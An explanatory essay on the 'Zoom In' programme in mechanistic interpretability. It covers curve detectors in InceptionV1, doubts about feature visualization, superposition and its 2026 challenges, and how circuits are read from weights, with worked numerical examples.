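# The three claims of "Zoom In": features, circuits and universality in neural networks

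## What did "Zoom In" claim, and how did it test a single feature?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain neural networks by working out what their individual parts compute. Much of its early programme comes from *Zoom In*, an essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, who all worked at the AI company OpenAI. The essay came out on 10 March 2020 in the online journal Distill, as the first article in a series called the Circuits thread. Nearly all its examples come from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories and was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. After thousands of hours of studying single neurons, the researchers had come to believe that most neurons respond to something a person can understand, and that the connections between them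 make sense too.

### Neurons, weights and directions

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In InceptionV1 that function is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is above zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network as a whole classifies its images well. The training procedure doesn't specify what any single neuron should respond to.

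Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and an image gives them activations of 3 and 1. Neuron C in the next layer has a weight of 2 from A and −1 from B. Its weighted sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so its activation is 5. A different image gives A and B activations of 1 and 4. The sum is then 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which ReLU changes to 0.

One can also plot the activations of A and B as a point in a plane, (3, 1) for the first image. A direction in that plane defines a weighted sum of the two activations. For the first image, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the direction (1, 0) gives 3, the activation of A. A single neuron is therefore the simplest case of a direction. Real layers have hundreds of neurons, so the space has hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

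InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each neuron produces a grid of activations, one per position, and the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights. Researchers count such a repeated unit, called a channel, as one neuron, which gives InceptionV1 about 10,000 neurons.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the hidden units of the MLP layers, the feed-forward part of each transformer layer. Every transformer layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream, and directions in that vector can represent features too.

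### The three claims

Olah and colleagues put their position as three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study them rigorously and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The authors called this universality.

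The essay's glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning that it assigns one number to each image. A *meaningful* feature genuinely responds to a property people can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear, though its response may be noisy. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of some features and the weights between them.

"Zoom In" modeled the form of its three claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839: the cell is the unit of structure in living things, it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and cells form much as crystals do. Biologists still hold the first two, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues cited it on purpose, because they thought a strong statement was worth making even at the risk of a similar failure.

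"Zoom In" presents its claims both as empirical statements about what networks are like and as normative ones about how it is useful to look at them. This makes the claims harder to refute than they first appear. Counterexamples directly weaken an empirical generalisation, but even after many of them, a method can still be worth recommending if nobody has a better one.

In 2020 the claim about features was the contested one. Some researchers considered the existence of meaningful neurons almost trivial. Others suspected that image networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns too faint for people to see, and that an apparent "dog neuron" responds to something that merely tends to appear with dogs. To answer these skeptics, "Zoom In" needed a way to show that a particular neuron detects a particular thing.

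### Seven tests on the curve detectors

"Zoom In" used curve detectors as a modest example of a feature. These are ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that fire where the image contains a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Curves are more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, but simpler than ears or faces, which many people doubted networks could detect. A follow-up article on these neurons, *Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), added most of the measurements.

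Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. For the curve detectors, this produces curves every time, even with an added term that rewards variety among the images. Everything in the final picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the test shows that curves cause the neuron to fire, rather than just accompanying whatever does. However, the method shows only what activates the neuron most strongly. A neuron that responds most to curves could still fire weakly for an unrelated kind of image.

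To look for such a second kind, "Zoom In" used dataset examples, ImageNet photographs that make the neuron fire to different degrees. The strongest examples contain clean curves in the expected orientation, and the moderate ones contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned. For neuron 3b:379, Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 images without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves in an opposing orientation. The labels separated well by activation, and strong firing reliably meant the image was a curve.

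But 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. "Zoom In" therefore also measured how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's expected value, which accounts for both the size of each activation and how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves together contributed 55% of that value.

The most troubling result is that, by a measure the article describes as conservative, almost half of 3b:379's output came from images where the labeller saw no matching curve. The article attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. In support, it shows which neurons in the previous layer caused 3b:379 to fire, and faint curves appear in many of the "unrelated" images. The explanation is plausible, but the display is itself a form of feature visualization, and one of the article's authors did all the labelling. Photographs also leave open whether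 the neuron responds to curves or to something that often appears with them, since many of its strongest examples are clocks.

Synthetic images showed that the neuron can respond to a curve without a clock. When the researchers drew plain curves and varied their orientation and radius, the best of them raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Drawn angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. The neuron also responds partly to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, which *Curve Detectors* treats as curves of infinite radius. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes could shift the activation by several standard deviations. And synthetic images can rule out only the alternatives that researchers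 think to draw.

Joint tuning concerns the family as a whole. The researchers took photographs that excite one curve detector and rotated them. Its activation fell away in a bell-shaped slope, and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. Unrelated neurons that all happened to respond to curved things would be unlikely to fire in such an orderly sequence. However, rotation alone cannot establish *what* the neurons are detecting, because a family of clock-hand detectors would give the same result. The coverage is also not quite even, with two large angular gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two orientations, help to fill these gaps.

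The remaining tests examine weights. The implementation test checks whether the incoming weights amount to a method for finding curves. They do, because the neurons draw mainly on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. This is the only test that could in principle catch a rare second cause of firing that no one has seen in an image, since that cause would have to come in through some weight. "Zoom In" reports no sign of one but acknowledges that many smaller weights remained unexplained. The test of use examines later neurons that take the curve detectors as input, and these respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. That makes it unlikely that the response to curves is an accident with no function in the network, but it cannot show that the detectors pass along only curves.

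For the last test, the researchers used their understanding of the real curve detectors to set the weights of artificial ones by hand, which required an explanation precise enough to build from. In *Curve Circuits*, by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), the artificial neurons approximate the real ones across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed method is enough to produce the behaviour on drawn curves, but the trained network may do something more on photographs.

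Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire and that each neuron responds to its own orientation. Other stimuli might also excite the neurons, but they concluded that any such stimulus must be rare or have only a weak effect. The tests together are much stronger evidence than any one alone, mainly because they have different weaknesses, and a neuron that only seemed to detect curves would have to pass all of them.

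### An unexpected feature and a high-level one

Nobody on the team had expected high-low frequency detectors, so they are the best answer to a sceptic who says the researchers found curve detectors because they went looking for curves. These neurons fire when one side of their patch of the image has fine, busy detail and the other side is smooth. Typical examples are a microphone's latticework or a hummingbird's head feathers in focus against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these neurons in layer mixed3a.

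The photographs are evidence against the obvious rival explanation, that the neurons detect the boundaries of objects, because the neurons also fire where brushed metal meets a shiny screen on the same music player. The researchers also tested the neurons on drawn patterns, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded only to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered the full circle. In the next layer, mixed3b, eight of the twenty neurons most strongly connected to this family help to detect boundaries of some sort. People found the feature by looking at the network, and it made sense once they had found it.

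The essay's high-level example is a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Some of the tests are laborious here, because drawing a dog's head from every angle takes a 3D model, whereas drawing a curve takes a line of code. For such neurons, Olah and colleagues relied more on feature visualization, photographs and circuits. In the slides for a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) showed how hard it is to tell what a neuron labelled 4b:409 detects. Photographs of dogs make it fire, but they would also do so if it detected only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Olah decided the matter from the feature visualization, which contained snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, so the interpretation depends heavily on a single method.

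According to the same slides, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well", with roughly 80% coverage in the early layers. The team had put months of work into ten of these. *Curve Detectors* defends the quicker readings, arguing that a feature visualization and a set of photographs, which take seconds to look up, are together strong evidence of a neuron's main function.

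### How far to trust feature visualization

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, challenged feature visualization, one half of that pair. They first built networks that produce misleading visualizations. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during feature visualization with more than 99% accuracy. The circuit passes on one neuron's activation for photographs and another's for visualization images. A neuron could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When they did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

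The Circuits thread studied an InceptionV1 that nobody had tampered with, so the experiment on the ordinary network is more relevant. If a visualization of the "cat" neuron in the last layer explains how the network handles cats, it should excite roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Evidently, an image can strongly activate a neuron through intermediate activations that photographs seldom produce.

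They also proved that knowing exactly which inputs give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, does not guarantee useful predictions of its other responses. For any rule that makes such predictions from this knowledge, there is a neuron with the same two extremes on which the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint. This holds even if one assumes that the neuron belongs to a trained network. The theorem does not show how often visualizations mislead in practice.

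Doubts about feature visualization only partly affect the evidence for the curve detectors. The layer-by-layer check used neurons in the last layer, where the class labels show what each neuron is for. It did not cover visualizations of neurons as early as mixed3b, which have far fewer layers in which to go wrong. More importantly, three of the seven tests (dataset examples, synthetic images and joint tuning) require only an input and an activation, not a visualization. The researchers also checked the hand-written weights without visualization, by comparing the artificial and natural neurons on drawn curves. The tests of implementation and use depend on visualization indirectly, because reading the weights requires knowing what the neighbouring neurons detect, and Olah's team often used visualizations as the "variable names" for those neighbours.

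The evidence for the dog-head neuron is weaker, because it relied on the visualization to distinguish a head from a snout. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization for exploration, not confirmation, and always together with other methods, as Olah had already advised. Photographs are not a perfect safeguard either. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents a way of altering a network that changes both its synthetic visualizations and its natural-image examples, though this again requires someone to manipulate the model. Poor tools can also hide meaning that is there. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata partly blames weak interpretability tools for the impression that InceptionV1's late layers were incoherent.

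### Is the feature a direction or a family?

Even if every curve detector is exactly what it seems, the phrase "correspond to directions" raises a separate difficulty. The ten neurons together represent the orientation of a curve, which is circular because a 360-degree turn brings the curve back to where it started. No single direction can distinguish all orientations. As a curve turns through a full circle, the activation along any one direction must return to its starting value, passing at least twice through the values in between, so different orientations produce the same activation. Two directions are enough, just as two coordinates are enough to locate a point on a clock face.

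The network uses a family of ten curve-detecting neurons, each tuned to a different orientation. A curve whose orientation lies between those of two neighbouring neurons makes both fire, and as the curve turns, the pattern of activations moves along a closed loop in the space of the layer. Olah and colleagues' glossary treats each neuron as a feature, "curve at this angle", and the family as a convenient grouping. One could instead call the loop the feature and treat the ten neurons as sample points on it.

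Later work on the same neurons fits either description. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on part of mixed3b. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which here had eight entries per neuron. Some entries matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations that no neuron covered. Gorton presents the latter as features that the neurons alone had not revealed, which supports the essay's choice of directions over single neurons. But a larger dictionary would also find extra curve detectors if the underlying object were a continuous loop, because it would sample the loop at more points.

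Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, provides a clearer case. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how it tracks the number of characters in a line of text so that it can break the line in the right place. They averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Replacing the model's position in that six-dimensional space with the position for another count changed where it broke the line, so the model uses the curve. The simplest test for a direction is to fit a straight-line readout of the count from the residual stream. That test succeeds almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be a perfect fit), so on its own it would wrongly suggest that the count is a direction.

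Gurnee and colleagues, who include Olah, also found ten dictionary features that divide up the same curve, each active over its own range of counts, and compared them directly with curve detectors. They regard the two descriptions as dual, meaning that one can follow either which features are active or the position on the curve. They explain the shape as a compromise between a separate direction for each of 150 counts, which would take up too much space, and a single direction, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

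The interpretability company Goodfire is less even-handed. Its *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects findings that language models represent days, months and numbers as loops and historical years as smooth curves, and that image models place colours on curved surfaces. It also reports an experiment where the choice of description matters. A small network had learned to predict the next frame of a simulation of a car driving in a valley, and its internal representations of the car's position lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the representation along this curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly over the hill, but when they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the images became garbled or the car jumped. Goodfire also objects that sparse autoencoders "shatter" such shapes into pieces whose labels conceal what the pieces have in common.

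All of this counts against taking "correspond to directions" as a general definition of a feature, though the finding that particular neurons detect curves at particular angles still holds. It also makes the comparison with cells looser. A biologist can count the cells in a piece of tissue, but the number of features on a loop depends on how finely one divides it, with ten for the neurons of mixed3b and more for Gorton's dictionary. Directions still have a practical advantage, because a sparse autoencoder can find them without researchers knowing beforehand what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues could describe the geometry because they already had a variable, the character count, to plot the curve against.

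## Do neurons with several meanings refute the claim about features?

"Zoom In" equated features with directions rather than neurons, partly because some neurons could not be understood on their own. The essay's example is 4e:55, a neuron in one of InceptionV1's later layers that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. Feature visualization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each recognisable as a separate thing, so they ruled out a subtle visual property shared by the cats and cars.

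Such neurons make weights hard to interpret because each weight is a single number. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections, and nobody can consider those individually. A positive weight from 4e:55 might mean that the later neuron detects cats, cars or both.

Read literally, the first claim is compatible with 4e:55, because a network could have one direction for cat faces alone and another for car fronts alone even if no single neuron matched either. But this defence is weak unless someone can find those directions and explain why the network wouldn't give each one its own neuron.

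### Cars among the dog neurons

In InceptionV1, one neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the car neuron feeds several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors. The mixing looked deliberate to Olah and colleagues because the network already had a clean car neuron and then mixed it with something else. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them.

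For example, suppose a network has three features, A, B and C, but only two numbers to store them in. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, the network adds the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, it multiplies the two stored numbers by the matching coordinates of that feature's direction, adds the results and applies ReLU.

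- If only A is active, the stored point is (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. The network recovers A exactly.
- If A and B are both active, the stored point is (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network recovers both features, but at half strength.
- If all three are active, their directions cancel and the network recovers nothing.

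Packing three features into two numbers works better the less often the features coincide. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, packing garbles only the roughly 0.03% of inputs on which two or more coincide. Giving A and B a number each would lose C on the 1% of inputs where it occurs. If each feature were active half the time, however, packing would garble half of all inputs. Larger layers have far more room for packing, because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Tigges and colleagues list Elhage and colleagues (2022) among the papers that established the theory.

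Someone who inspected the two stored numbers one at a time would see mixtures, since A raises the first number and B and C both lower it. But each of the three directions corresponds to a single feature. Superposition could therefore explain polysemantic neurons and preserve the claim about features.

A neuron can have several meanings without superposition, though. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. The features may be perpendicular to one another but tilted relative to the neurons. For example, two neurons can hold features along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) without overlap, and each neuron will still respond to both. The network may also represent its features nonlinearly, or combine parts in a way that involves no features at all. So 4e:55 by itself was weak evidence for superposition. The car circuit was better evidence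 because it seemed to show the packing step.

### From neurons to learned directions

If networks pack features like this, researchers should look for the directions instead of interpreting individual neurons. Early results on language models supported this approach. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability. According to Cammarata, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

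Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a kind of learned dictionary that Gorton later used to find extra curve detectors in mixed3b. A dictionary with more entries separates finer distinctions but gives a picture that is harder to follow. For several years, the results from these dictionaries were the main practical argument for treating directions rather than neurons as the basic units.

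Later work raised doubts about whether the dictionaries describe the network. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries trained on the same data learn different sets of features when training starts from a different random seed, so two researchers studying the same neurons may find different features. Other researchers got good interpretability scores from dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights. Those transformers had learned nothing, so a good score alone can't show that a dictionary has found what a trained network learned.

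The dictionaries also leave a lot out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing one layer's residual stream with a good dictionary's version of it usually makes a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits means inserting dictionaries at several layers at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

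### Cammarata's reversal

Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, withdrew it on 15 October 2026. Superposition requires a neuron in a later layer to read the car back out, just as the worked example needs a readout along each direction. Cammarata reports that nothing reads that combination of dog neurons. He adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

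In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, 高 (2026) describes how Cammarata's team investigated the supposed dog neurons. The team used AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and cut connections one at a time, and concluded that the neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. A car seen from the front activates them, and their signal goes to both the car circuits and the dog circuits. Dogs had dominated the visualizations because ImageNet has far more pictures of dogs than of cars, so the optimisation kept producing a dog.

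Cammarata also attributes the different responses of neuron 4e:55 to a shared cause. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), he re-examined the neuron's images and connections and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and some rising flames or jets of water also excite it, while soft, round shapes suppress it. 高 explains that whiskers and fur appeared in the older visualizations because those patterns are so common in ImageNet.

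In 2020, "Zoom In" cited the visualization as its reason for ruling out a common property. This is the mistake Geirhos and colleagues warned about, using a visualization to confirm an interpretation. The new reading is also risky, because a determined observer can find something in common between any two things. The fact that round shapes suppress the neuron is some evidence for the new reading, since there would be no reason to expect this if the neuron merely lumped cats with cars. However, a V shape fits foxes and car fronts better than it fits furry legs. The natural check is to draw plain Vs with no animal or car in them, as the researchers did with curves.

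People could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made them look messier than they were. When he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the training data and model size the same, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. DeepTech identifies the improved network as ConvNeXt, a newer design with residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A neuron that covers many kinds of car in the smaller versions divides into neurons for particular kinds in the larger ones.

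He also tried to force superposition. Mixed3b has no bypass, so he cut it from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons leads to features being packed together arbitrarily, those ten should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features. Instead, one neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten separate curve detectors, and two others responded to round shapes.

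This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons alone doesn't give them several meanings, but mixed3b is an easy test. Packing several features into one neuron helps only if they seldom occur together, and curves, lines and textures appear together in most photographs. Cars and dogs, the original example, are much better candidates for sharing a neuron, so the results from later layers matter more than those from mixed3b.

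Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its meaning in branching steps. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This neuron would look polysemantic to someone who examined it only at the end of training. The danger is that a chain of associations can connect almost anything, and one of the article's illustrations links yellow flowers to broccoli. But the idea can be tested, because the intermediate meanings should appear in the right order during training. Cammarata says they have done so everywhere he has looked.

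### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a modern open language model. Its neurons can output positive or negative numbers, so he counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles instead of neurons raises the share with one main job, because a neuron with unrelated jobs for positive and negative values counts as two single-job poles.

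The figures also depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations are counted. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people connected with Trump, and whether that is still "one thing" is a matter of taste. Automated tools can also find more meanings than a neuron has. One tool attributed unrelated jobs to a *Titanic* neuron that often fired when the next word was "boat". The tool missed this pattern because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough indication. The difference between it and the 1.7% from 2023 can't be read as progress, because the models, tools and standards all changed.

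A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts new cases. DeepTech describes a trial in which AI agents used existing explanations of 200 randomly chosen neurons to write examples that should make each neuron fire, and near misses with a similar meaning that should not. Among the explanations that the team could assess, 76% of the positive examples made the neuron fire strongly, as did 11% of the near misses.

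Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the technical companion on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many small sub-networks. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every pass through the model. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

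Next they traced which earlier components made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped these pathways into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only this description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than near misses. In the range where a neuron fires strongly, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

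These results support the claim that the neurons are interpretable when they fire strongly, which is narrower than the claim that they are "already clean". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their method also addresses a different question, because they group a neuron's firings mainly by what each one does in the network and only secondarily by how similar the texts are.

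### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

A neuron that fires for many reasons can still have only one kind of direct effect. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an MLP neuron in a transformer multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. The input affects only the size and sign of that contribution.

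Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model made by Meta. It activates on questions about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases the neuron adds "John". It looks as arbitrary as 4e:55 once did if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

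In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on 23 November, the same researchers translated neurons' output vectors into words and checked the translations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

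This eases the problem of the 25 connections. If a neuron's output has one meaning, that meaning is the same for later neurons whichever of five causes activated it. Researchers still have to explain why the neuron fired, which a description based on output alone won't do. Shone and Dunlap could use neurons' outputs to steer a model's behaviour about as well as with trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

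### The objections

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, includes three critical responses to the October essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, and objected that the essay would give the public too optimistic a view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

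The November papers partly answer Potts, since they supply measurements where the essay had given estimates. They do not answer Hilton, because being able to interpret any chosen neuron is different from having interpreted them all and knowing how they work together. Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question. The choice of test texts also matters. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold up on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Unexpected behaviour is most likely under those conditions.

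Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe that networks are readable. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, in The Information, reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Shone and Dunlap's agreement is therefore stronger evidence than another Goodfire paper would be. They did their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which had invested heavily in dictionaries. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, had reached a similar view before the dispute began. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as dictionary features.

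The most substantial challenge to the numbers is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-mixture-of-experts models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Granite family, the number rose only 1.4-fold.

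The study also recalculated the share of neurons kept in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one sub-network that is active for every token. With that sub-network included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with the 7.8% they had reported for the expert neurons alone. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons.

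This doesn't show that any particular neuron is unreadable. In this study, "clean" means sparse, whereas Cammarata mainly uses it to mean legible. But a person can't read an explanation of a single word that involves 286,000 parts, even if each part is legible.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to reconcile the theory with the new evidence. In a well-trained model that is close to full capacity, she expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do. In addition, Goodfire's VPD method finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

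Her division fits the worked example, where two plain numbers store the features and ReLU is applied only at the readout. It also fits the counts for Gemma 3. The largest model needs 286,000 neurons for each token, and they all write into a residual stream of a few thousand numbers. Unless most of these neurons repeat one another, their contributions must overlap there, even if each neuron is clear by itself.

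## Can circuits be read from a network's weights?

The second claim of "Zoom In" is that researchers can explain how neurons work together by reading the weights. They would need this explanation even if every neuron had one clear meaning. In the slides for his 2020 talk, Olah split the job into understanding the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. This order explains why researchers often looked at the weights of a network's first layer, whose inputs are pixels, but seldom at those of later layers, whose inputs are other neurons, which they would have to understand first.

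### The curve circuit

A 5×5 grid of weights connects a simpler, early curve detector to a later one in mixed3b that prefers the same orientation. Each weight corresponds to one position of the early neuron relative to the later one. When the early neuron fires at that position, it excites the later neuron if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

Olah and colleagues found that the strong positive weights in this grid form a curve with the same shape and orientation as the curve the later neuron detects. The surrounding weights are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve, each where it would be if a larger curve ran through the patch.

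An early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same curve. These weights probably remove an ambiguity in the early detectors' responses. *Curve Detectors* reports that the curve neurons in mixed3a have "echoes", weak responses to curves turned by 180 degrees, and that those in mixed3b do not. Inhibition from the opposite orientation would account for the difference. When an early detector's orientation differs only slightly from the later one's, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better.

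If a later neuron prefers a different orientation, the whole arrangement of weights is rotated to match. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this kind of symmetry equivariant. A convolutional network is designed to reuse its weights at every position but not at every angle, so the rotated copies come from training. Distill's index to the Circuits thread says that networks naturally learn such copies, connected by symmetric weights.

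Equivariance saves work, because someone who understands one curve detector largely understands all ten. It also makes the interpretation more credible. A made-up explanation might fit one grid of 25 numbers, but rotated versions of it would be unlikely to fit the other grids too.

### Weights between directions

When a feature is a direction rather than a single neuron, the weight between two features must be calculated from the weights between neurons. The essay's glossary gives the formula *n*₁*Wn*₂ᵀ, where *n*₁ is a direction in the earlier layer, *n*₂ is a direction in the later layer, and *W* is the matrix of weights between the two layers' neurons.

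Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D. A has a weight of 2 to C and 1 to D, and B has a weight of −1 to C and 3 to D. Suppose also that the earlier feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8) over A and B, and the later feature is the direction with the same coordinates over C and D.

1. The earlier feature's effect on C is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4.
2. Its effect on D is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.
3. Along the later direction, these combine to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.64, which is the weight between the two features.

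If the directions are simply A and C, the formula gives 2, the ordinary weight between those neurons.

The formula leaves out ReLU. If only B fires, with an activation of 1, C receives a sum of −1 and D receives 3, so the formula gives a reading of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 1.8. But ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the true reading is 2.4.

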